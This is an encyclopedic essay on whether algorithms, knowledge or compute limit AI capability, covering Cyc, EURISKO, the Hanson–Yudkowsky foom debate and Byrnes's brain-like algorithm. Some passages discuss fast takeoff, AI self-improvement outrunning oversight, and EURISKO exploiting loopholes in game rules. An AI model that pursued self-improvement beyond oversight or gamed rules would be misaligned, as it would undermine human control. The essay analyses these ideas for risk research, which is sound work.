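# Whether algorithms or accumulated knowledge limit general capability in AI

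## What it means for algorithms or knowledge to limit capability

General capability in artificial intelligence (AI) means competence across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about what limits it. Some hold that AI systems mainly lack knowledge, which people or the systems themselves must gather piece by piece. Others hold that the systems need a better way of learning, which would make the knowledge easy to acquire. A third view is that the amount of computation matters more than either. The dispute is older than the language models behind today's chatbots, and the answer affects whether AI would improve gradually or in a jump.

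### Algorithms, knowledge and compute

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data and computation into a trained system. A neural network consists of many simple, connected calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Its learning algorithm includes the architecture (how the calculations connect), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the training objective (the score that the adjustments should improve). Accumulated knowledge is all the facts, skills and methods the system has been given or has learned, whether they are in written rules, training data or the weights. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

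Some older programs kept knowledge and algorithms separate. The builders of Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, wrote common-sense facts by hand as logical statements, and separate software drew conclusions from them. Neural networks blur this division. A fairly short program trains the network, producing billions of weights that nobody wrote. Those weights hold both facts and methods, such as ways of adding numbers or of picking up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. Such a method counts as knowledge because the network learned it from data, but it also works as an algorithm whenever the model runs.

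The relation between procedure and learned content is unusually exact in *tufazip* (He, 2026), a recent file-compression program. It compressed one billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105.39 million bytes using a network of 163 million weights that keeps learning as it works through the file. The receiver's copy of the program repeats the same learning steps as it unpacks the text, so it ends up with the same weights without the sender transmitting them. At two bytes each, those weights would fill about 326 million bytes, three times the size of the archive. They are determined entirely by the program, the text and a starting network that takes up 4.33 million bytes. The starting network is hard to classify because it was trained beforehand, which makes it learned content, but anyone who runs the program receives it as part of the procedure.

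Data preparation raises the same difficulty. A filter that removes junk from a collection of web pages is software that someone had to invent, but it works by changing the data the model is trained on. Whether researchers count the filter as part of the algorithms or part of the data can change their answer to whether algorithms or knowledge limit capability.

### How a language model learns

Most current systems start from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus. Greene (2026) describes the steps in *Compression and Intelligence*. The weights begin as random numbers. The model reads a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program measures how far the predictions missed the real text, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the real text a higher probability.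 Developers hope that the regularities the model learns will also help it predict text it has not seen.

The measure of the miss is the loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, its surprise at that token is 1 bit; if it gave one eighth, 3 bits. The loss is the average over the text:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers usually report it on text held back from training, because a model could do well on its own training text by memorizing it. Some give the same information as perplexity, which here is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 bits means a perplexity of 8: on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

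*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness what this one process produces. This claim helps explain why people on different sides of the dispute can each find support in the same model. Those who stress algorithms can point to how simple and general the process is, while those who stress knowledge can point to the enormous corpus it needs.

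After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers or actions and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. For example, the model might write fifty solutions to a mathematics problem. A checker marks the ones that reach the right result, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in those. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes this stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A company could therefore improve its models a good deal with no change in pretraining loss.

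Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. If one learner needs a thousand labeled photographs to recognize birds as well as another does after a hundred thousand, it is a hundred times as sample-efficient on that task. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom He cites, similarly defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Prior knowledge matters because someone who already knows two hundred kinds of bird will learn the next one quickly, even with no better learning algorithm than a beginner has. Sample efficiency also differs from compute efficiency, since a program can use more computation to learn from less data by studying the same few examples repeatedly.

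### Measuring an improvement

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by converting them into compute. If a model needed $10^{21}$ FLOP of training to reach some level of performance, and a new method reaches the same level with $10^{20}$, the method has a compute-efficiency gain of 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss, which has a gain of 2. Gains multiply when they do not interfere with each other, so these two would combine to give a gain of 20.

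If a new method is ten times as efficient, a lab can use less compute to train an equally capable model, or it can keep using $10^{21}$ FLOP and get a model that the old method would have needed $10^{22}$ FLOP to match. In the second case, the lab's effective compute is $10^{22}$ FLOP, which is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more careful definition, which allows for gains that may differ between small and large training runs. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one matches it with $C/f(C)$, where $f(C)$ is the gain at that scale. When $f$ grows with $C$, the improvement is scale-dependent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Davidson's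 invented numbers give it a gain of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 at $10^{25}$, so someone who tested it on a small run would probably dismiss it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts innovations the same way, comparing each new method with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one.

The measure records how much compute an improvement saved, but not whether the improvement was an algorithm. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls the common term "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer because better data save compute too. Its example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities for about 3 percent of the training compute, a roughly thirtyfold gain. Much of that gain comes from knowledge BERT had already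 acquired in its own training, and the 3 percent figure excludes the compute used for that training.

The measure assumes that the old method would reach the same performance given enough compute. If the old method never would, the gain has no finite value, and this is roughly what some people mean when they say that an algorithm is missing.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument goes astray because people offer evidence on one question as though it settled another.

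What drove past progress is a historical question. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that from 2019 to 2025 better public data produced a compute-efficiency gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from better model recipes. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes a large part of the recent rise in AI capability to better algorithms. These claims may not conflict, because Patel and Han tested published methods in small pretraining runs, while McCandlish was speaking about recent progress at the frontier, and "algorithms" in such remarks can easily include work on data.

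The bottleneck for the next step is the input whose increase would raise capability most while the others stay fixed. Inputs often depend on each other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example from AI research, where researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work, and the computers are of little use without researchers to decide what to run. In one model that Tadepalli uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to labor$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$. Doubling labor alone raises that rate by 46 percent, doubling compute alone raises it by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it. Ten times the labor with the same computers yields only about 3.5 times the progress. We shouldn't expect those exponents to hold for data and learning algorithms, but the same reasoning applies. Improving the learner helps little if it has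 already exhausted its corpus, and enriching the corpus helps little if the learner cannot use what was added.

The input that mattered most in the past may therefore matter less next year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, and that pretraining then began to improve again. A forecaster in 2025 who extended the recent pattern would have missed the change.

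Whether improvements come in a few large pieces or many small ones is also a separate question from whether algorithms or knowledge limit capability. Algorithms could improve through a thousand minor adjustments, and knowledge could arrive all at once if somebody opened a huge private archive. The usual example of a large improvement is the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies nearly all language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that it improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.2, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because efficiency gains multiply, logarithms give a fair measure of each one's share of the total. On that basis, the transformer supplied about a fifth of nine years of progress, which is a lot for one idea but leaves most of the progress to other changes.

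### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The best-known debate on these matters predates transformers. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a long series of posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. The institute collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

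Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. That November, Hanson said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

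Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson argued against it. The audience favored the motion 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided. Hanson claimed the win, but put it in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

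During the evening, Hanson traced their dispute to a leaning toward "architecture or content". Architecture meant the basic structure of a mind, including how it learns, and content meant what it knows and can do. Hanson leaned toward content and Yudkowsky toward architecture. The terms match learning algorithm and accumulated knowledge fairly well, though neither man was describing a language model; they had in mind hand-written programs and computer copies of human brains. The boundary between the two was hard to draw even then. Hanson allowed that Yudkowsky might classify most of what fills a powerful mind as architecture, but thought that architecture in a million little pieces was in effect content. In a post a few days later, Hanson said the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, which concerns both what is missing and how large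 the pieces are.

Yudkowsky also distinguished that evening between whether a program could absorb the world's existing knowledge very quickly and whether a single group would have such a program before everyone else. The first question depends only on algorithms and knowledge, while the second also depends on secrecy, copying and trade among developers.

The answer matters for AI risk mainly because it affects how much warning people would get. If general capability requires a learning algorithm that nobody has found, the text and computers it would use already exist, so finding it could quickly raise competence across many fields, before testing and oversight designed for weaker systems caught up. If general capability requires more knowledge instead, it should rise field by field, quickly where data are plentiful and slowly where people have to collect them. That would leave more time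 to notice trouble, although a system could still become dangerous in one field, such as breaking into computers, while remaining poor at others. Neither inference is certain. Better algorithms might come in small steps, and in 2011 Hanson granted one way for knowledge to arrive all at once: a computer model of a scanned human brain, which would be useless until it was nearly right and would then work as well as the person.

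## The case that accumulated knowledge is the limit

Douglas Lenat, the computer scientist who started Cyc, worked for about forty years on the idea that AI systems fall short mainly because they know too little. He argued for it most fully in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. These programs give advice in a narrow field by applying rules collected from its specialists. The paper's central claim, the Knowledge Principle, is that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task, including methods and rules of thumb as well as facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that general methods of reasoning, though they apply everywhere, rule out too few of the possible answers on a hard problem.

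### The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis

Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and colleagues built at Stanford to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Given the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, it had to find which arrangement of atoms fitted the data. Each added source of chemical knowledge cut the number of candidates:

| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
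|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a computer 43 million times as powerful could have searched through all the candidates instead, perhaps by 1995, but in 1965 it was easier to ask chemists what they knew. So knowledge can replace a lot of compute, at least on a problem like this. The example doesn't compare knowledge with a better learning algorithm, because people supplied Dendral's rules.

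Other expert systems seemed to confirm the principle. Their reasoning software was simple and often just tried every rule, yet 50 to 1,000 if-then rules were enough to match an ordinary practitioner at many narrow tasks. Roughly doubling the number of rules took a program most of the way to expert level.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also made a bolder claim, the "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis. They argued that intelligent behavior requires no sophisticated control method that is still undiscovered, and that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough for knowledge to be the main limit. This hypothesis directly contradicts the view that an algorithm is missing. Someone could accept the Knowledge Principle but reject this hypothesis, for example by holding that competence needs vast knowledge that only a new learning algorithm could acquire.

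Expert systems were known to fail badly just outside their specialty. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People in unfamiliar situations use more general knowledge or borrow from a distant field. An engineer facing a strange circuit may just switch it off and on, or may think of leaks in water pipes. The Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent performance often depends on doing both, so a program needs very broad ordinary knowledge as well as its specialty. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming and the evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis strong.

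### Why AM and EURISKO ran dry

Lenat came to these views through two programs that were supposed to make discoveries by themselves. AM, short for Automated Mathematician, appeared in 1976. It started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering those programs. For instance, it could change one "set" to "list" in the definition of a set of sets and get a list of sets. AM reached arithmetic this way, but then its useful discoveries dwindled. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared."

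Lenat's first explanation was mostly about representation, the form in which AM stored its ideas. In *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), he wrote that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs, which happen to correspond well to useful mathematical ideas. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes to them mostly produced junk. AM also lacked heuristics, or rules of thumb, suited to the new fields it opened up. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown wrote that AM's ultimate limitation appeared to be its inability to discover such heuristics.

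EURISKO, the successor, could therefore revise its own heuristics. The results were terrible at first because each heuristic consisted of large blocks of code. Lenat split the blocks into small labeled parts, cutting their average length from 60 lines to 3, and the altered heuristics began to be useful.

The program's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design fleets of warships under some 200 pages of rules. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours of computer time, simulating battles and drawing design rules from the results. Its fleet of 96 slow, heavily armored ships beat opponents who mostly brought about 20 large ones. Lenat, who removed bad heuristics each morning, gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40. Many of its ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced the crew to the next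 lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. After the first hit, 100 were left and the ship could fight as before.

Lenat thought that EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped here, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. This fits poorly with the Knowledge Principle, though people had barely explored the game and the computer could simulate it completely.

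By 1987 Lenat had a different explanation for why both programs stalled. He and Feigenbaum wrote that the programs had too little of what everyone knows about the world, and that the limit was neither computer time nor the need to learn new representations. This may be right, but the history of the two programs doesn't establish it. Changing EURISKO's representation had revived it for a while without adding much common sense, which fits the view that the learning method was at fault about as well as it fits Lenat's explanation. To separate the two, someone had to build a large base of common-sense knowledge and see whether learning sped up.

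### The more you know, the faster you learn

The argument for building a large knowledge base was that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. A person who understands contagion can grasp what a computer virus is from one sentence, while someone who doesn't must first learn about contagion. Lenat (1989) concluded in *When Will Machines Learn?* that learning on a human scale requires knowledge on a human scale, and that programs learned slowly because they started with almost no knowledge.

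This suggested a plan in three stages. People would first type in a broad base of knowledge. The system would then know enough to learn by reading, and on reaching the frontier of human knowledge it would go on by making discoveries. A simple equation captures the first two stages. Let $K$ be the amount the system knows, $c$ the steady rate at which people add to it, and $rK$ the rate at which the system adds to it by itself:

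$$\frac{dK}{dt}=c+rK$$

While $K$ is small, nearly all the growth comes from the typists. Once $K$ passes $c/r$, the system learns faster than they can type, and growth becomes nearly exponential. Lenat called the manual stage priming the pump.

The argument depends on $r$, how well the system turns existing knowledge into new knowledge. If its learning procedure is poor, $r$ is close to zero and no realistic number of entries brings the crossover. Lenat and Feigenbaum assumed that $r$ would be respectable once the knowledge was in place. They considered the objection that babies seem to learn from nothing, and answered that evolution has given newborns brains well suited to learning about the world. That answer gives considerable support to the other side. In 1989 Lenat described a second route, which was to work out all those inborn dispositions, build them into a machine with a body, and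 let it grow up, but he judged that typing in knowledge was more practical.

### Cyc

Lenat began Cyc in late 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, mainly to record what the writer assumed readers already knew. Typical entries were that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table.

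Early estimates of the work needed to encode knowledge now look modest. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) estimated that encoding a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a significant gain in performance from under a million frames (structured entries, each describing one concept), which would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade of work. Marvin Minsky had made one of the calculations behind the million figure, multiplying four lasting memories an hour by the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 to get 800,000.

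In 1989 Lenat reported that Cyc had half a million entries. He expected a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when it should become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself. His answer to the question in his title, when machines would learn, was "September 1, 1994", and he was only partly joking. He was encouraged that each new fact took less work to enter than the one before. After that date had passed, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted about a million handwritten axioms and a person-century of work, and now had high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years.

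MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and that a company named Lucid was selling its services. One customer, the Cleveland Clinic, wanted help finding patients for clinical studies. The job required new entries in the knowledge base and a new interface for the doctors, so Cyc was still far from learning a new field by reading about it. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the final size at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is ten times the labor and four times the money estimated in 1987, and Cyc never achieved self-sustaining learning.

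### What failed

Cyc's knowledge base may have been too small. In 2011 Hanson still thought this was possible, and that Lenat might instead have chosen the wrong content or format. But in 1989 Lenat had estimated that he needed tens of millions of items of common knowledge, and Cyc eventually held that many. Either his estimate was far too low or size wasn't the problem.

The estimate could well have been too low, because it counted things a person could put into words, such as facts, stories and methods. Much of what people know may be fine judgments about what is likely or similar, which no one could put into words. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting the connections in a brain gives far larger numbers, but they set those aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

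Cyc's handling of uncertainty shows how closely its logical format was connected to entering knowledge by hand. At first every assertion carried a number for how certain it was. Lenat dropped this scheme because it became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc then treated most assertions as true by default, with occasional notes that one was more likely than another. A neural network avoids this problem because training sets the numbers. It's hard to blame Cyc's format separately from the manual entry, because people can write statements like "birds fly" by hand but not a billion consistent weights.

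Outsiders had little chance to settle the matter. Stephen Wolfram, who built the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha and knew Lenat for four decades, recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat promised him access to Cyc several times but he never got it. Liu also says the company's secrecy worsened the lack of evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. Cyc's failure is good evidence against hand-coding as a route to self-sustaining learning. It is weaker evidence against the principle that competence rests on knowledge, because a system can hold 30 million assertions and still lack most of the knowledge that matters.

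### Hanson's argument from innovation

Hanson drew on Lenat in his debate with Yudkowsky. In a 2008 Overcoming Bias post, he took Lenat's program EURISKO to show that architecture is overrated, and he urged anyone who admired the program, as Yudkowsky did, to take Lenat's conclusion seriously. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after their 2011 debate, gave five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare.

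The most general argument comes from research on economic and technical innovation, which, as Hanson reads it, finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations of wide scope are rarer, and they usually need many small supporting ones before they become useful. A steam engine is of little use without better boilers, valves and lubricants, and people who know how to use it. "Intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, so a single insight that improved all of it would have extremely wide scope. Expecting such an insight therefore requires strong, specific evidence.

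That is a reasonable starting point, but it allows exceptions. Small improvements can supply most of the value in an economy even if a few large ones transform a particular field. Hanson's reasoning is also more about the size of the improvements than their kind.

A second reason, from AI itself, is that older researchers commonly said each "new" architecture mostly rearranged earlier ones. The transformer partly supports this, since its designers combined attention, residual connections and normalization layers that others had already invented. But that rearrangement produced a large gain, so the observation is little help in predicting how much the next one might produce.

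Hanson also argued that human dominance came from spreading innovations through culture, and cited Lenat's verdict on EURISKO. Finally, he argued that most AI successes had come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power, or when people combined many small contributions, as in IBM's quiz-show program Watson. The point about hardware supports the case for compute at least as much as the case for knowledge.

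### "The dataset, nothing else"

The modern version of this view replaces hand-entered facts with training data. James Betker, then at OpenAI, stated it in a 2023 blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. After training many image and text generators, Betker had noticed that models of quite different design produced much the same images when trained on the same data for long enough. Betker concluded that the dataset determines a model's behavior, so the name of a chatbot really refers to a dataset. In this view, architecture and optimizer are just ways of using compute to approximate that dataset.

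Jack Morris, an AI researcher, applied the idea to history in *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets* (2025). Morris counted four breakthroughs and argued that each opened up a new source of data. Deep networks for recognizing images learned from a large collection of labeled pictures, transformers from internet text, later models from human ratings of answers, and reasoning models from the verdicts of automatic checkers. The underlying learning methods were mostly decades old. Patel and Han's estimate that better data contributed more than better model recipes supports the same view.

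Betker's observation holds only if the model has enough weights and training. It therefore describes where different designs end up, but not how much computing they need to get there. A lab with a fixed budget may never reach that point with the worse design. The observation also applies only to designs that already learn well. A program that counts which word follows which would never come to resemble a modern chatbot, however long it trained on the same text.

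The same caution applies to Morris's history. The web was full of text for years before anyone built a network that could use it so well, so each of the four episodes also needed a method that could use the new source. The two posts support the narrower claim that once several competent designs exist, changing the data may alter what a model can do more than switching between those designs would.

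### The objection from systems that learned by themselves

Language models learned on their own much of what Cyc's staff entered by hand. Wolfram suspects they could now generate many of Cyc's statements fairly successfully. They also often seem to use logic, though nobody built it into them, and Wolfram thinks they picked it up as Aristotle did, from patterns in what people say. He thinks their success with common sense strongly suggests that it doesn't require a deep logical structure, but he allows that they may be much less efficient, and perhaps less reliable, than a direct symbolic approach.

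This counts heavily against Lenat's reasons for starting with hand-coding. In 1995 he gave the example of police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence." A reader knows that "they" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat argued that statistics could not settle such cases and that a system needed common sense first. He also believed that writers hardly ever state common sense, because it would insult the reader. But they imply it all the time. Few books mention that you have to be awake to eat, yet in thousands of stories people wake up and then have breakfast, and a model has to learn this pattern to predict the next word well.

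Hanson made a related mistake in expecting that AI systems able to use Cyc would arrive well before systems able to use ordinary human writing. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked whether an AI might skip Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly what happened.

Defenders of the knowledge view reply that language models became competent by absorbing humanity's written record, which took billions of people centuries to produce, and not through a clever algorithm alone. On this view, the success of language models vindicates the Knowledge Principle on a larger scale than Lenat imagined, and he was wrong only about how to enter the knowledge.

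The reply defends the principle but not the bolder hypothesis that researchers already had all the methods they needed. Lenat and Feigenbaum had mocked colleagues who sighed, "If only our neural net were big enough." Much of the written record existed in 1987, but adding more text would have done little for the programs of the time because none of them could learn much from it. Some mixture of learning algorithms and compute limited them. Models can now learn from nearly anything people have written down, so a shortage of knowledge could limit them in a way that it couldn't limit EURISKO.

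## The case that a better learning algorithm is the limit

Lenat wanted to give a machine enough knowledge to start learning, whereas the opposing camp wants a machine that learns so well that it needs to be given little knowledge. They argue that a good enough learner can find out most of what it needs by watching the world, reading and trying things. People have already written down far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and most observations are easy to collect. They conclude that knowledge would be easy for such a learner to acquire, and that AI is limited by the lack of a good enough learning algorithm.

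The equation that describes Lenat's plan also shows why someone might put the learner first. Once people stop typing in entries, knowledge grows as $K_0e^{rt}$, so the time needed to reach some target $K^*$ is

$$t=\frac{\ln(K^*/K_0)}{r}$$

If the target is a million times the starting amount of knowledge, the system needs a time of $13.8/r$ to reach it. Starting with ten times as much knowledge cuts this to $11.5/r$, a saving of one sixth, while learning ten times as fast cuts it to $1.4/r$. The comparison favors faster learning because the equation assumes that there is always more to learn at the same rate. If the facts have to come from a three-year drug trial, a better learner still has to wait three years. The equation also doesn't show how hard it would be to raise $r$ tenfold, and much of the dispute is about that.

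### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky made this kind of argument in "Artificial Addition", a parable he posted on Overcoming Bias in 2007, before he debated Hanson. In the parable, people can add by instinct but don't understand addition. Their engineers build calculators by entering facts such as "seven plus six is thirteen" one at a time, and their experts conclude that a general calculator will need an enormous number of such facts. Anyone who understood addition could replace them all with a short procedure. Arithmetic suits the argument unusually well, though, because many other facts can't be derived from a short procedure. Even a very good general learner would have to look up the capital of France.

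In the 2008 debate, Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the tools never made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson used this example to support his general point that a few key insights are rarely enough.

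In comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky asked what separated Engelbart from the first living things and human brains, the two earlier cases in which he thought something had taken over the world. He considered farming too low a standard of comparison. He attributed the difference largely to how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability to produce. Engelbart's tools helped his staff but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own learning algorithm would be changing the part of itself that does the thinking. This claim about self-improvement is independent of the argument that knowledge is easy to acquire, since a superb learner might be unable to improve its own design and a mediocre one might manage it slowly.

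Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2021, in long written discussions with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, summed up Yudkowsky's position as a "pit of generality" that an AI is bound to fall into, improving drastically, once it gets close enough to the edge. Yudkowsky was confident of this for an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, especially one that could read its own source code and test altered copies of itself. He was less sure the further an AI was below that level. He considered it a separate question whether ability would also climb steeply before that point, just from training a bigger model for longer.

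Yudkowsky conceded in the same discussions that deep learning had become general sooner, and more from scale alone, than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his argument required. The same development also weakens the argument a little, because the engineers in the parable get nowhere until somebody understands addition, while the developers of language models got a long way without understanding intelligence.

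### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes a detailed recent version of this case in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects somebody to discover a different and fairly simple learning algorithm that can reach that level. His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. People used that one algorithm to invent farming, science and rockets.

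Byrnes takes general intelligence to be the ability to work out things one doesn't already know. He imagines a million sped-up copies of von Neumann, none of whom has heard of cryptocurrency. They spend a day, which for them is months or years, reading the background and playing with the code. By the end, they understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert. Similarly, he thinks an AI system will learn a job such as industrial design as a new employee does, so neither people nor AI systems will have to adapt AI to the job. Economists tend to expect people to do that adapting, and many researchers expect AI systems to do it.

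He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so the new system would need $2\times10^{22}$. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, and to finish in a couple of weeks. These figures are roughly consistent, since ten chips running at a peak of about $10^{15}$ operations a second each would need 23 days. He thinks that once the new approach was doing anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of further research would separate it from superintelligence, and that this might take between zero and two years. He puts its arrival at "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

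An obvious objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes grants that such oversights are rare, but points out that people could have invented wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin years earlier than they did. He also mentions causal inference, the study of what causes what, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, though in none of them was an industry spending billions of dollars to find it.

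Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a better objection in a comment on the post. Greenblatt argued that before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have a worse version of it, perhaps combined with a language model. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in learning, but a company with a large cluster would run it anyway. Greenblatt therefore expects a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

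Byrnes had asked what could hold the new approach back between its first impressive results and superintelligence, and said he saw nothing that would. Greenblatt's comment suggests that the slow work of making the algorithm efficient could. Byrnes looked for evidence in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer and the choice of good settings for it, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He thinks this suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach allows, so a new approach would leave little room for years of gradual improvement. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

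The estimate can also support Greenblatt's view. If the first brain-like system were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and its efficiency improved by 30 percent a year, closing the gap would take about 26 years. Byrnes would answer that small training runs let people test ideas much faster, and that neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers that contain hints. He may be right, but he is guessing about an algorithm that nobody has seen.

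### How long is a learner?

The programs behind today's systems suggest that a learner can be simple. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines a language model in about 300 lines of Python and trains it with about 300 more. Given enough text and compute, it reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A commenter on a later post by Byrnes estimated that a script for reinforcement learning would take 500 lines. These counts exclude the large software libraries the programs use, but those libraries mostly make ordinary arithmetic run quickly.

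The program also hardly grows as the model gets better. Going from 10 layers to 100 means editing one number, though training the larger model may take far more compute. In Cyc, by contrast, each additional piece of competence meant more entries and more staff. Progress would have to come in pieces if a general learner needed gigabytes of hand-written code, but if the whole specification would fit in a few thousand lines, one group could plausibly write it, and there is less room for the million small contributions that Hanson expected.

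But the text that nanoGPT learns from is part of the recipe too. As with the compression program tufazip, the program $p$ and the data $D$ determine the weights $W$ if the training run is exactly repeatable, so apart from a small constant

$$\text{information in } W \le \text{length of } p+\text{length of } D$$

A 600-line program takes up perhaps 24 kilobytes. The corpus for reproducing GPT-2 takes up about 17 gigabytes, roughly 700,000 times as much. The program can be short because nearly everything the model will know is in the corpus. Proponents of the algorithm view can reply that the corpus was already freely available. That is a fair point for ordinary text, but less clearly so for skills that people never wrote down.

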